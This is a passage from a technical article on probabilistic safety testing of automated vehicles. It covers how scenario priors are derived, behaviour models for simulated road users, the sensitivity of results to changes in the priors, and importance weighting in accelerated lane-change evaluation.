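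α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x)),

and a condition x belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold.

The result gives limits but not probabilities, because the method removes repeat visits to the same condition before building the region. A state recorded a thousand times therefore counts as much as one recorded once. A score of 0.99 means that a condition is close to recorded ones, but it doesn't measure how often the condition occurs. The method keeps the visit counts as documentation, so an engineer could use them to estimate frequencies separately.

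Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two aircraft collision avoidance systems whose true domains they knew. More than 99% of the validation points it accepted were inside the true domain. But at the threshold the method chose, it accepted only 59% of the points inside the vertical system's domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's, because the recordings did not reach large parts of either. A convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the data, wrongly accepted 55% of points from a region they had deliberately excluded, compared with 4% for their method. A scenario program that draws each feature independently from its recorded range covers an even larger region than the hull, so it can easily generate combinations that never occur.

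Wiesbrock's model assigns probabilities to operating conditions. His introductory example is a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% if the numbers are swapped. Wiesbrock uses the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about 3 to 4, and calculates an accuracy of 90.7%. This figure assumes that the camera sees dogs and cats in proportion to their numbers. A camera on a street would probably see more dogs, since people walk them, so even correct official statistics can give the wrong frequencies for what a system encounters.

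Test logs can also supply probabilities. Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, describe a warehouse robot's surroundings with four yes-or-no features: a doorway, an obstacle, a person and another robot. This gives 16 situations, and the tests provide the probabilities of moving from one to another. In their example, a robot with nothing around it has a 5% chance of meeting another robot in the next step and a 3% chance of meeting a person. If the testers arranged those meetings, the percentages reflect the test schedule more than normal warehouse operation. The method also drops situations that did not occur in testing, which gives them a probability of zero.

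### Checking a program against recorded scenes

An engineer can search real data for scenes that a scenario program could have produced. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) wrote an algorithm for this in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*. It takes a Scenic program and a labeled image, tries different ways of matching the labeled objects to the objects in the program, and turns the program into mathematical constraints. A solver then checks the features one at a time, such as whether the ego vehicle is on the road and whether the other car is at a permitted distance. The image matches if some choice of the program's random values would produce the image's labels.

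The researchers tried five programs on 700 Boston images from nuScenes, a public driving data set. For comparison, three people searched the same images by hand, and the researchers counted only matches on which all three agreed.

| Scenario | Matches found by people | Matches found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing an intersection | 5 | 7 |
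| Ego vehicle driving against traffic | 0 | 2 |
| Four vehicles on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the people had found. Of its 16 additional pedestrian images, 8 were correct and 8 came from faulty labels, such as one that placed a pedestrian in the intersection when they were on the sidewalk. Searching all 700 images took 7 to 40 minutes per scenario.

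A match means only that the program gives the scene a probability above zero. `Range(5, 50)` matches a gap of 40 meters whether such gaps are common or rare, and Kim and colleagues leave queries that account for likelihood to future work. The search also can't check features that the labels lack. The labels in this experiment contained positions, headings and object types, so a search with the braking program could not have checked speed or weather. The counts don't estimate exposure either, because the researchers had removed images with more than four objects to make the manual search easier, which also removed much of the dense traffic.

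The search is still useful for testing priors. If many recorded scenes of cars following each other fail to match the program, its ranges or requirements exclude real traffic. An engineer can also check frequencies by counting matches for a narrower version of the program. On a straight road, 6.25% of the braking program's scenes have gaps below 20 meters. If 30% of the matching recordings had gaps that short, the program would make close following much too rare for those roads.

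*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to video, so that it also checks what each agent does over time. The search replaces the probabilities inside behaviors with sets of possible actions, so a match still gives no information about frequency. The algorithm was right on 16 of 20 short videos, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5, both 2024 models. With so few videos, chance could explain the lead over GPT-4o. The algorithm's errors came from the labels, which in one video had a car switching between a left and a right turn when it was only turning left.

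### Measuring how well a set of scenarios represents the road

A representativeness measure compares frequencies directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement* sorts both the test scenarios and the real conditions into categories, such as rainy, urban and night. It then computes the total variation distance,

D = ½ Σ |πₖ − θₖ|,

where πₖ is the share of test scenarios in category k and θₖ the estimated share of real conditions. A distance of 0 means identical shares, and 1 means no overlap. The real shares are uncertain, so the method combines a prior estimate with road observations and varies the strength of the prior.

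Suppose 40% of the test scenarios are rainy, experts expect 30% rain on the road, and 12 of 60 independent road observations are rainy. If the experts' estimate counts as 5 observations, the combined estimate is (1.5 + 12)/65, or 20.8%, and the distance D between the test and road rain rates is 0.19. If it counts as 20, the combined estimate is 22.5% and D is 0.175. The range from 0.175 to 0.19 reflects only the strength of the prior. The 60 observations alone are compatible with 11% to 32% rain, so the true distance could lie well outside that range.

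The paper's example uses 32 categories and 1,600 synthetic test scenarios that deliberately overrepresent bad weather, night driving and heavy traffic. It reports distances between 0.001 and 0.005 and calls the scenarios highly representative, yet the stated oversampling alone should put the scenarios about 0.11 away from the assumed road conditions. The example describes no separate road observations, and the distances grow with the strength of the prior exactly as they would if the 1,600 test scenarios had also served as the observations. In that case, the calculation compared the scenarios with a slightly changed copy of themselves. The measure needs road data that was not used to build the test set.

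*Scenario Parameter Generation Method*, the 2022 work on kernel density estimates, uses a measure based on the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the values are. If every simulated gap is one meter too long, the Wasserstein distance is one meter. The total variation distance could be zero or large for the same error, depending on where the bins begin and end. The paper applied its measure to braking and cut-in scenarios to check that the generated values were realistic and as varied as the recorded ones.

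### Other cities and other seasons

A prior fitted to data from one city in summer describes only that city and season. More summer recordings from there will not help, because they will still contain no snow. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) similarly notes that a car that is safe on a clear highway may not be safe in a city or in bad weather.

An engineer can sometimes reuse part of a prior in a new city. The joint distribution of weather and gap can be written as P(weather) · P(gap | weather), so the engineer can keep the recorded gaps for each kind of weather and replace only the weather frequencies with the new city's. This requires that drivers in both cities react to weather in the same way, and that the original data include enough of each kind of weather to estimate the gaps, so recordings without snow cannot provide gaps for snow.

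An engineer can test whether a prior transfers by fitting it without one of the recorded cities or months and comparing its predictions with the data left out. If a prior fitted to Boston and Detroit predicts that 5% of gaps are below one second, but recordings from Phoenix show 12%, the prior needs Phoenix data before anyone uses it there. The comparison is worth repeating after deployment because speed limits, road layouts and the mix of vehicles change.

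## How is the behavior of other road users modelled?

A prior on gaps or speeds describes only how a run starts. After that, every simulated driver decides many times per second whether to brake, steer or accelerate, partly in response to the ego vehicle. A scenario program therefore also needs a behavior model, a rule by which each agent chooses its actions.

### A probability for every step

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, write the probability of a run as a product:

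P(run) = P(s₀) · ∏ₖ P(uₖ | sₖ).

The state sₖ contains the position, speed and heading of every vehicle at step k, and uₖ contains the actions that the other road users take at that step. The product has no separate factor for the ego vehicle, but the ego vehicle's actions help determine every state after the first. If its software makes random choices, the product must include another factor for them.

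Two systems tested with the same program can meet different traffic, because other drivers may react to the system being tested. Suppose a driver in the next lane merges in front of the ego vehicle with a probability of 5% per second if the gap there is longer than 20 meters, and 0.5% per second if it is shorter. Over 30 seconds, a car that always leaves a long gap meets a merging driver in 79% of runs, and a car that always leaves a short one in 14%. Traces recorded with one car therefore do not show how often the other would fail, even though the behavior model is the same.

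The formula assumes that a driver's next action depends only on the current state, but real drivers also have habits. *Challenges of Data-Driven Simulation of Diverse and Consistent Human Driving Behaviors* (Kujanpää, Baimukashev et al., 2024) argues that a realistic simulator must reproduce both the differences between drivers and each driver's consistency over time. A tester can keep the formula by making the driver's type part of the state and sampling it once per vehicle.

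A small change in a per-step probability can change the result a lot. Suppose the driver ahead brakes hard with probability 0.001 in each second, and a braking component fails in 5% of the 30-second runs in which this happens and in no others. About 3% of runs (1 − 0.999³⁰) include hard braking, so the component fails in about 0.15% of all runs. If the probability is 0.01 per second instead, about 26% of runs (1 − 0.99³⁰) include hard braking, and the component fails in about 1.3% of all runs. The satisfaction probability drops from 99.85% to 98.7%, although the component and the starting scenes are the same.

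The right probability also depends on the length of a step. In a simulator with ten steps per second, if an author wants a 0.01 probability of hard braking per second but enters 0.01 per step, the driver brakes hard in 95% of runs. The correct value per step is 1 − 0.99^0.1, or about 0.001.

The example also shows that a model that ignores driver types can underestimate repeated hard braking. Suppose every driver in one kind of traffic brakes hard with a probability of 0.001 per second, while in another a tenth of drivers do so with a probability of 0.01 per second and the others never do. The average rate is the same, and the share of runs with at least one hard braking is similar (3.0% and 2.6%). But the share with two or more is 0.04% in the first and 0.36% in the second. A component that can handle one hard braking but not two would fail more than eight times as often in the mixed traffic.

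Testers can fill in P(uₖ | sₖ) in several ways, and each gives the satisfaction probability a different meaning:

| Other road users | Reaction to the ego vehicle | What the satisfaction probability describes |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | None | Recorded scenes in which nobody responds to the ego vehicle |
| Scripted maneuvers with random parameters | Only what the script contains | Runs in which the scripted maneuver happens |
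| Rule-based driver models | Follows a formula | Traffic made up of drivers who obey the formula |
| Models learned from driving data | Follows patterns in the data | Traffic as a neural network imitates it |
| Adversarial agents | Aims to cause a failure | Deliberately hostile traffic, unless the tester weights the results |

### Replayed and scripted traffic

In a replay, every other road user repeats a recorded path. The movements are real, but a replayed driver cannot brake in response when the tested car slows down earlier than the recorded car did. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that replayed cars sometimes drive into the tested car from behind, so they report collisions caused by the tested car ("at-fault" collisions) separately from all collisions.

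Counting only at-fault collisions, rather than all collisions, can reverse a safety ranking of driving policies. Cornelisse and colleagues tested policies on 10,000 recorded Waymo scenes. One policy, trained without human data by driving among copies of itself (self-play), collided in 2.7% of scenes and was at fault in 2.1%. SMART, a neural network that imitates recorded drivers, collided in 4.4% but was at fault in only 1.6%.

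The way other road users were modelled also changed the results. Policies trained directly against replayed traffic had an at-fault collision rate of 0.2% to 0.3% in replays, but 0.8% to 1.2% when copies of the same policy drove the other cars.

A script gives the author more control. If a Scenic behavior makes a car cut in during every run and the system fails in 0.1% of runs, 0.1% is the failure probability given a cut-in. At the recorded rate of 4.7 cut-ins per hour, the system would fail about once every 213 hours, if the automated car meets the same kind and number of cut-ins.

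The trigger for a scripted maneuver also affects its difficulty. Fremont and colleagues give the example of a badly parked car that pulls into the road as the ego vehicle approaches. Suppose the ego vehicle starts 60 meters away and the parked car pulls out after five seconds. An ego vehicle driving at 10 m/s is then 10 meters away, one at 8 m/s is 20 meters away, and one at 13 m/s has already passed. If the parked car instead pulls out when the ego vehicle is 20 meters away, the distance is the same at all three speeds.

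Liu and colleagues use scripted traffic in their Driver Licensing Test, which checks basic skills in 14 situations. The other vehicles keep a constant speed and do not react. For cut-ins, the researchers extracted 11,701 examples from a public data set and described each by its relative speed and distance. They left out trivial and unavoidable cases and placed more tests where avoiding a crash requires hard braking. Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, failed 14 of 46 cut-in cases and passed 6 of the 14 situations.

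The 30% failure rate for cut-ins does not apply to ordinary traffic because hard cases are overrepresented. The scoring raises the rate further, since each case runs three times and fails if any run ends in a collision. A case with a 20% chance of collision per run therefore has a 49% chance of failing.

### Rule-based drivers

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula for following another car. At each step, it sets the follower's acceleration to

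a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g*/g)²], with g* = g₀ + T·v + v·Δv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the follower's speed, v₀ its desired speed on an empty road, g the gap and Δv the rate at which the gap closes. The desired gap g* is the sum of a minimum distance g₀, the distance covered in a time gap T, and an extra distance for closing in on a slower car. The parameters a and b are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable deceleration, and the exponent δ is usually 4.

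If a car follows at 20 m/s behind another at 15 m/s, with v₀ = 30 m/s, a = 1.5 m/s², b = 2 m/s², T = 1.5 s and g₀ = 2 m, the desired gap is 2 + 30 + 28.9, or about 61 meters. If the actual gap is 40 meters, the formula gives an acceleration of −2.3 m/s², which is moderate braking.

Lane changes follow a companion rule called MOBIL. It takes the acceleration the driver would gain and adds the combined gain of the followers in the old and new lanes, multiplied by a politeness factor p. The driver changes lanes if the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose the driver would gain 0.6 m/s², the new follower would lose 1.5 m/s² and the old follower would gain 0.2 m/s². The sum is 0.47 m/s² with p = 0.1 and 0.21 m/s² with p = 0.3. At a threshold of 0.3 m/s², only the less polite driver changes lanes.

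With fixed parameters, both rules always give the same action in the same state, so randomness has to come from noise or a prior on the parameters. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, use both. They draw a driving style for each vehicle and hide it from the system under test. The drivers' desired time gaps range from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, which is about 9 to 15 meters at 30 m/s. They choose these aggressive values to produce more dangerous situations, then reweight the results to represent normal traffic.

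Engineers developed most such models to study traffic flow. In *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) warn that these models can bias safety tests considerably, because nobody checked whether their distributions match real driving. They instead model driver actions as random and fit the distribution of those actions to recorded driving. Because small errors at each step can add up, they then adjust the model so that its long-run distribution of states matches the recorded one.

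### The Driving Intelligence Test

Liu and colleagues, whose group at the University of Michigan includes Yan, built a complete traffic environment for a second test, the Driving Intelligence Test. The environment simulates Mcity, the university's test site, which has six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The background cars follow the IDM, with parameters from Waymo recordings and a study of 100 ordinary cars. They change lanes using a rule from the traffic simulator SUMO.

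These rules normally produce no crashes, so the researchers added human error. At each step, every simulated driver may start to overlook other vehicles, traffic lights or signs for a while. The researchers set the probabilities of these lapses using Michigan crash data from 2016 to 2021. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the data. The mix of crash types and locations was close to that in Ann Arbor.

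Liu and colleagues present this agreement as validation, but they had used the same crash data to set the lapse probabilities. The agreement therefore shows that the calibration worked, but not that the model would predict crashes in other years or places. Frequent short lapses and rare long ones could also produce the same crash rate while giving an automated car very different chances to react. The researchers had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times.

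Crashes at a human rate are too rare to measure efficiently, so in each dangerous moment the test selects the background car most likely to hit the ego vehicle. It multiplies the probability of the predicted collision by 3,000, with a cap of 0.1 at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. All other cars drive normally. The test weights each result to correct for the changed probability.

Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 laps in simulation, which took 936 hours of computing. Each lap ended when the car finished the route or crashed. The tests covered urban roads with a 30 mph limit, in daytime and without rain. Autoware received the true positions of all objects instead of using its perception software. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

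The system crashed once every 332 miles in ordinary simulated traffic, so 100 crashes would have taken about 33,000 miles. A system as safe as a human driver would take 33 million miles to crash 100 times. Adversarial traffic is therefore most useful for testing systems much safer than the one in this study.

The crash rate excludes laps in which the simulation or Autoware behaved abnormally, for example by getting stuck. Some of these laps may have been Autoware failures, though not crashes, because the test revealed a bug that made Autoware stop permanently in a roundabout when another car entered at a particular angle and distance. The developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it.

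Autoware also failed to slow down for drivers who were about to enter a roundabout without yielding, which led to several crashes. How often such crashes happen depends directly on the error model. If simulated drivers overlooked other cars half as often, Autoware would probably crash less, even with the same software. A factor of 1,000 is large enough to tolerate inaccuracies in the error model, but if a car is only slightly safer than a human driver, the error model could determine which of the two appears safer.

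The researchers repeated the test on the real Mcity track with a Lincoln driving among virtual cars. They saw several kinds of crashes there too, but did not estimate a crash rate.

### Agents learned from driving data

A neural network can learn P(uₖ | sₖ) from recordings without a formula for driving. SMART, for example, divides movement into half-second pieces and chooses each vehicle's next piece from a vocabulary of 2,048. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product formula as Liu and colleagues, with the network's output as the probability of each action.

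The way a simulator samples from that output can remove rare actions. A common method keeps only the K most likely pieces at each step. With K = 32, the other 2,016 are never sampled, even if the network gave one of them a small but realistic probability. If hard braking is among those 2,016, the satisfaction probability describes traffic in which nobody brakes hard in that state.

Researchers usually score such agents with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. The simulator generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 agents, according to *ECoSim* (2026). The score measures how likely the recorded movements are under the distribution of the simulated ones. It combines features such as speed, distance to other objects and distance to the road edge. Collisions count more heavily than distances, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).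 The organizers change the details every year. The 2025 version added traffic light violations and gave speed a weight of only 0.05, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025).

The combined score runs from 0 to 1. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that agents that keep a constant velocity score 0.40 on the 2025 leaderboard, while its own model scores 0.71. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) measured 0.653 for the rule-based simulator SUMO and 0.751 for SMART on the 2024 version. Much of SUMO's shortfall was in its vehicles' motion, such as their speeds and accelerations.

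Liang also ran the simulators for 60 seconds. SMART had a lower collision rate than SUMO (0.35% against 0.47%), but its agents left the road almost three times as often (2.06% against 0.73%). TrafficBots, another learned model, had a collision rate of 25%, although its realism score of 0.699 was higher than SUMO's. A good score over eight seconds therefore doesn't guarantee plausible traffic in a longer test.

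Other results show that the most realistic model is not always the safest. In the experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755. A self-play policy trained with 30 minutes of human driving data scored 0.725 but was at fault in 0.7% of replayed scenes, less than half SMART's rate.

Wang and colleagues counted collisions among all moving agents. In the recordings, 0.56% of agents overlapped with another, presumably mostly because of inaccurate labels. In simulation, the share was 3.13% for SMART and 3.41% for CAT-K, a refined version of SMART. A car at 30 mph covers about 0.07 miles in eight seconds, and Michigan's crash rate implies a crash probability of about 0.00002% over that distance. Even after subtracting the 0.56%, SMART's agents collide more than 100,000 times as often as that rate implies. A satisfaction probability computed in such traffic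 could depend mostly on the simulator's errors.

Wang and colleagues trace some of these mistakes to missing causes in the data. A driver may brake for an obstacle that the recording car cannot see. The network then learns that drivers sometimes brake for no reason, and its agents stop on clear roads. The agents can brake as often as real drivers do, but in the wrong situations. Adding a program that makes abnormal actions less likely reduced the share of CAT-K's agents that collide to 2.46%, but the realism score fell from about 0.76 to 0.72. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower score to the benchmark, which rewards similarity to the recordings.

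The score is also too coarse for the braking example. The 32 simulated versions of a scene add up to 256 seconds. In 77% of scenes, a driver who brakes hard with a probability of 0.001 per second would not brake hard in any of the 32 versions, so in most scenes the score cannot distinguish this driver from one who never brakes hard. Training on the score can also make it weaker evidence. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the score as a reward, so a high score partly shows that the training succeeded.

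A tester can instead count the relevant action. If hard braking occurs once per 1,000 seconds, it takes about 28 hours of recorded car following to collect 100 examples. The tester can then compare the recorded rate with the simulated rate, separately for short and long gaps.

### Do people drive differently near automated cars?

All of these models learn from or imitate human traffic, but several experiments suggest that people treat automated cars differently. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes studies in which drivers kept shorter gaps behind automated cars and merged abruptly in front of them. One group of researchers disagreed and attributed the reactions to people's trust in the technology, not to how the cars drove. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites a field test in which 18 participants accepted smaller gaps near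 automated cars, and another study in which drivers reacted differently only if they could recognize the car as automated.

The way a driver follows another vehicle may depend less on the type of vehicle ahead than on the driver. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) tested this in a driving simulator with automated trucks. The type of vehicle ahead mainly changed how often drivers closed up behind a truck, and had less effect on how they followed once there. Following behavior also varied far more between drivers than between vehicle types. A behavior model with a realistic mix of drivers would therefore cover much of the range of following behavior, at least behind trucks.

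But a wide mix of drivers doesn't correct for a shift that affects all of them. Suppose a driver traveling at 20 m/s stays 1.5 seconds, or 30 meters, behind the car ahead and takes 1.3 seconds to react. If both cars brake equally hard, the driver needs a gap of 26 meters and stops in time. If the same driver stays only 1.2 seconds, or 24 meters, behind an automated car, the cars collide. The study of trucks also provides little evidence about people who merge abruptly because they expect an automated car to yield.

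A better reply is to include the kind of car in the state and estimate P(uₖ | sₖ) from traffic around automated cars. Waymo's recordings provide some of this data. They come from its own cars, whose roof sensors are easy to see, so nearby drivers may have adapted to them. The older study of 100 ordinary cars cannot contain this effect. Liu and colleagues took IDM parameters from both sources, so a tester could run the same system once with each set. A difference between the results would show how much the choice of data matters for that system, though it would not prove that drivers adapted, because the roads and years differ too. The recordings also need updating, because drivers may behave differently once automated cars become familiar.

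## How far does the result move when the priors change?

Suppose a perception component meets its contract with probability 0.99 in dry weather, 0.95 in rain and 0.80 in snow (invented figures). Its satisfaction probability is the average of these three numbers, weighted by how often each kind of weather occurs:

p(D) = 0.99 · P(dry) + 0.95 · P(rain) + 0.80 · P(snow).

| Prior | Dry | Rain | Snow | Satisfaction probability |
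|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.913 |
| Mild climate | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.981 |
| Snowy winter | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.925 |

If the requirement is 0.95, the same component passes under the mild-climate prior and fails under the other two. Increasing the number of runs per prior from 1,000 to 100,000 makes each 95% interval a tenth as wide, but the gap between the mild climate and the snowy winter is still 0.056.

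Some errors in the prior matter much more than others. The component fails in 5% of rainy scenes, which is exactly what the requirement allows, so the amount of rain never changes whether it passes. It fails 4 percentage points less often than allowed in dry scenes and 15 points more often in snowy ones. The component therefore passes as long as there are at most 4 snowy scenes for every 15 dry ones, and an engineer with little time should measure that ratio first. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) uses a model of accident rates for this kind of sensitivity analysis, but notes that there is not yet a reliable way to estimate all of its parameters.

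Real systems can vary more than this invented one. The MetaDrive driving policy described earlier met the same specification in 38% of traces on one route and 98% on another. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes on public roads between June 2025 and April 2026: 254 in San Francisco, 186 in Los Angeles, 134 in Phoenix and 74 in Austin. These counts don't show which city is hardest, because the cars may have driven more in San Francisco. The federal crash file doesn't record mileage, so the paper derives it from totals Waymo has published.

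### Reusing tests for a different prior

A tester who has already run the simulations doesn't need to repeat them for every climate. Let q(x) be the probability with which the tester drew scene x, t(x) its probability under the target prior, and f(x) the probability that the system fails in it. The failure probability under the target is

Σ t(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [t(x)/q(x)] · f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over tests drawn from q, where each failure counts t(x)/q(x) times. This ratio is the test's weight, and the method is called importance weighting.

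If tests are drawn with equal probability from the three kinds of weather and the target climate is mild, the weights are 0.85/0.333 = 2.55 for dry scenes, 0.39 for rain and 0.06 for snow. Suppose the tester ran 1,000 tests in each kind of weather and saw 10 failures in dry scenes, 50 in rain and 200 in snow. The weighted number of failures is 25.5 + 19.5 + 12 = 57. Dividing by 3,000 gives a failure probability of 0.019, so the satisfaction probability is 0.981, as in the table.

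Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because fewer tests determine most of the average. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

nₑ = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which is roughly the number of direct tests that would give the same precision. For the move from equal weights to the mild climate, it is about 45% of the tests. For tests drawn in the mild climate and reweighted to the snowy winter, it is about 20%. A thousand mild tests contain only about 20 snowy ones, each with a weight of 15, so one more failure among those 20 lowers the estimated satisfaction probability by 1.5 percentage points.

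The formula treats the weights as unrelated to the results. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on importance sampling, points out that they are in fact linked, and gives a variance formula that takes the results into account. It changes the figures considerably:

| Tests drawn with | Target | Worth in direct tests, by effective sample size | Worth when results are included |
|---|---|---|---|
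| Equal weights | Mild climate | 45% | 77% |
| Mild climate | Snowy winter | 20% | 9% |
| Equal weights | Snowy winter | 88% | 109% |

In the first row, the large weights fall on dry scenes, where the component almost always passes and the results vary little. In the second row, they fall on snowy scenes, where the results vary most. The third row exceeds 100% because the equal weights put slightly more tests in snow, the main source of uncertainty, than the snowy winter would. A tester who expects readers from several climates would do better with equal weights than with tests drawn for the mild climate.

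*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) makes the same point in general terms, that a set of weighted samples can estimate one quantity well and another very badly. Owen's example is a software project with ten tasks of random length, where he estimates the probability that it takes more than 70 days. When he made all ten tasks four times as long on average, 10,000 runs had an effective sample size of 4.9, and a single run carried 43% of the weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks that determined the finishing date. The effective sample size was 7,470 out of 200,000 runs, which still looks poor, but the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with direct sampling. Those runs were as precise as about 240 million direct ones, because the event was very rare and the new distribution produced it often.

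A tester can also lose precision by weighting the wrong outcome. In the move from equal weights to the mild climate, adding up weighted passes instead of weighted failures would make 3,000 randomly drawn tests only about as precise as 45 drawn directly from the mild climate, because the total would depend mostly on how many dry scenes were drawn. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tests solves this problem.

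### Scenes that the first distribution left out

Weighting cannot recover scenes that the tester never drew. Suppose the first program had 87% dry scenes, 13% rain and no snow. After reweighting to the snowy winter, the dry and rainy tests contribute a failure probability of 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.015, so the tester would report 98.5% instead of 92.5%. The tester cannot detect the problem from the effective sample size, which is still 82% of the tests, but can detect it from the average weight, which is 0.7 instead of 1 because 30% of the target is missing. Dividing by the sum of the weights hides this shortfall and gives a result of 97.9%.

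Giving snow a very small probability has almost the same effect as excluding it. If one scene in 10,000 is snowy, a batch of 1,000 tests contains no snow about 90% of the time.

*Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) gives the exact condition, which is that the sampling probability must be positive for every scene that can occur under the target and lead to a failure. The tester may leave out scenes in which the system cannot fail, but has to know which ones those are. For example, the aggressive traffic of Cao and colleagues contains no driver who prefers a time gap above 0.5 seconds, so their reweighted estimate leaves out any crash involving such a driver.

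One way to limit the importance weights is to draw some of the tests from the target distribution, which Owen calls a defensive mixture. If 10% of the tests come from it, no weight can exceed 10, however the tester chose the other 90%. The tester has to know the target in advance, so this doesn't help a reader who later needs results for a different climate.

### Why the probability of each draw belongs in the log

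To compute a weight, the tester needs the actual probability of drawing each scene, which may differ from the probability written in the program. The braking program from earlier lists rain with a probability of 25%, but its soft requirement raises rain's share of the drawn scenes to 62.5%. For a city where 25% of scenes are rainy, the correct weights are 0.4 for rain and 2 for sunshine. A tester who used the 25% from the code would give every scene a weight of 1 and overcount rain by a factor of 2.5.

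Hard requirements cause a different difficulty. The probability of an accepted scene is D₀(s)/D₀(R), its probability before rejection divided by the acceptance rate. The tester can compute D₀(s) from the code while the program runs, but usually has no formula for D₀(R). The acceptance rate is 400/900 for the two-second rule on a straight road, but on a real map, with bends and cars that must fit on the road, the tester has to estimate it. In the straight-road example, leaving it out would make a true failure probability of 1% appear as 2.25%.

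Scenic reports how many draws each scene took, which is enough to estimate the acceptance rate. With 1,000 accepted scenes at an acceptance rate of 44%, the standard error is about 2.4% of the value. The alternative is again to divide by the sum of the weights, because the unknown constant then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) starts from this case, a target known only up to a constant. Owen explains that the tests must then cover every scene in the target, including harmless ones, because these also contribute to the sum of the weights. For a rare failure, the best sampling distribution makes the system fail in only half of the tests, and the other half are used to estimate that sum.

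If the new prior changes random choices made during the run, such as when the car ahead starts to brake, the log also has to include those choices and their probabilities. Without these probabilities, a stored set of tests supports estimates only for the distribution that produced it.

### A bound for readers without the log

A reader who has only the published results can still limit how far the satisfaction probability could move. If two priors D and D′ differ only in how often each condition occurs, then

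|p(D) − p(D′)| ≤ TV(D, D′) · (best conditional result − worst conditional result).

Here TV is the total variation distance from the section on data sources. It equals the probability that has to move between conditions to turn D into D′. In the worst case, all of that probability moves from the best condition to the worst, which gives the bound.

Between equal weights and the mild climate, the distance is ½ (0.517 + 0.203 + 0.313) = 0.517. The conditional results range from 0.80 to 0.99, a spread of 0.19, so the bound is 0.517 × 0.19 = 0.098, while the actual change is 0.068. The bound is loose because much of the probability that moves to dry weather comes from rain, where the component is only slightly worse, but the bound is calculated as if all of it came from snow. Between the mild climate and the snowy winter, most of the probability that moves is exchanged between dry weather and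 snow, so the bound of 0.067 is closer to the actual change of 0.056.

A tester can also use the bound to find a distance the prior can move without making the component fail. The component exceeds its requirement by 0.031 in the mild climate, and 0.031/0.19 is about 0.16, so it would still pass under any prior within a distance of 0.16 of the mild one. A later section discusses guarantees like this, which hold for a whole set of priors.

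Without the results per condition, the reader has to assume a spread of 1, which gives a useless bound of 0.517 for the first pair. The bound also fails if "snow" means light flurries in one data set and blizzards in the other, because the 0.80 then no longer applies to both.

### The accelerated evaluation of lane changes

Importance weighting became well known in vehicle testing as a way to save time. A tester samples dangerous situations more often than they occur, then weights the results to reflect how often those situations really occur. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to cars that cut in ahead of an automated vehicle.

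Their data came from a University of Michigan project in Ann Arbor, in which 98 cars carried cameras that measured the distance to other vehicles. The researchers found 403,581 lane changes and kept about 174,000 in which the gap was closing. They described each by the speed of the car changing lanes, the distance to it and the time to collision. They drew speeds directly from the recordings and fitted curves to the inverses of the other two variables, so the dangerous cases fell in the tail of each curve.

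The researchers tested a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and an emergency brake modelled on a 2011 Volvo. They used the cross-entropy method to shift the sampling distribution, batch by batch, toward lane changes that had ended badly. They then ran the final tests and weighted each result by the ratio of its original probability to its shifted probability. They stopped when the 80% confidence interval was within 20% of the estimate on either side.

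| Event | Miles of normal driving | Miles simulated | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (car enters a zone close to the other vehicle) | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Moderate to fatal injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

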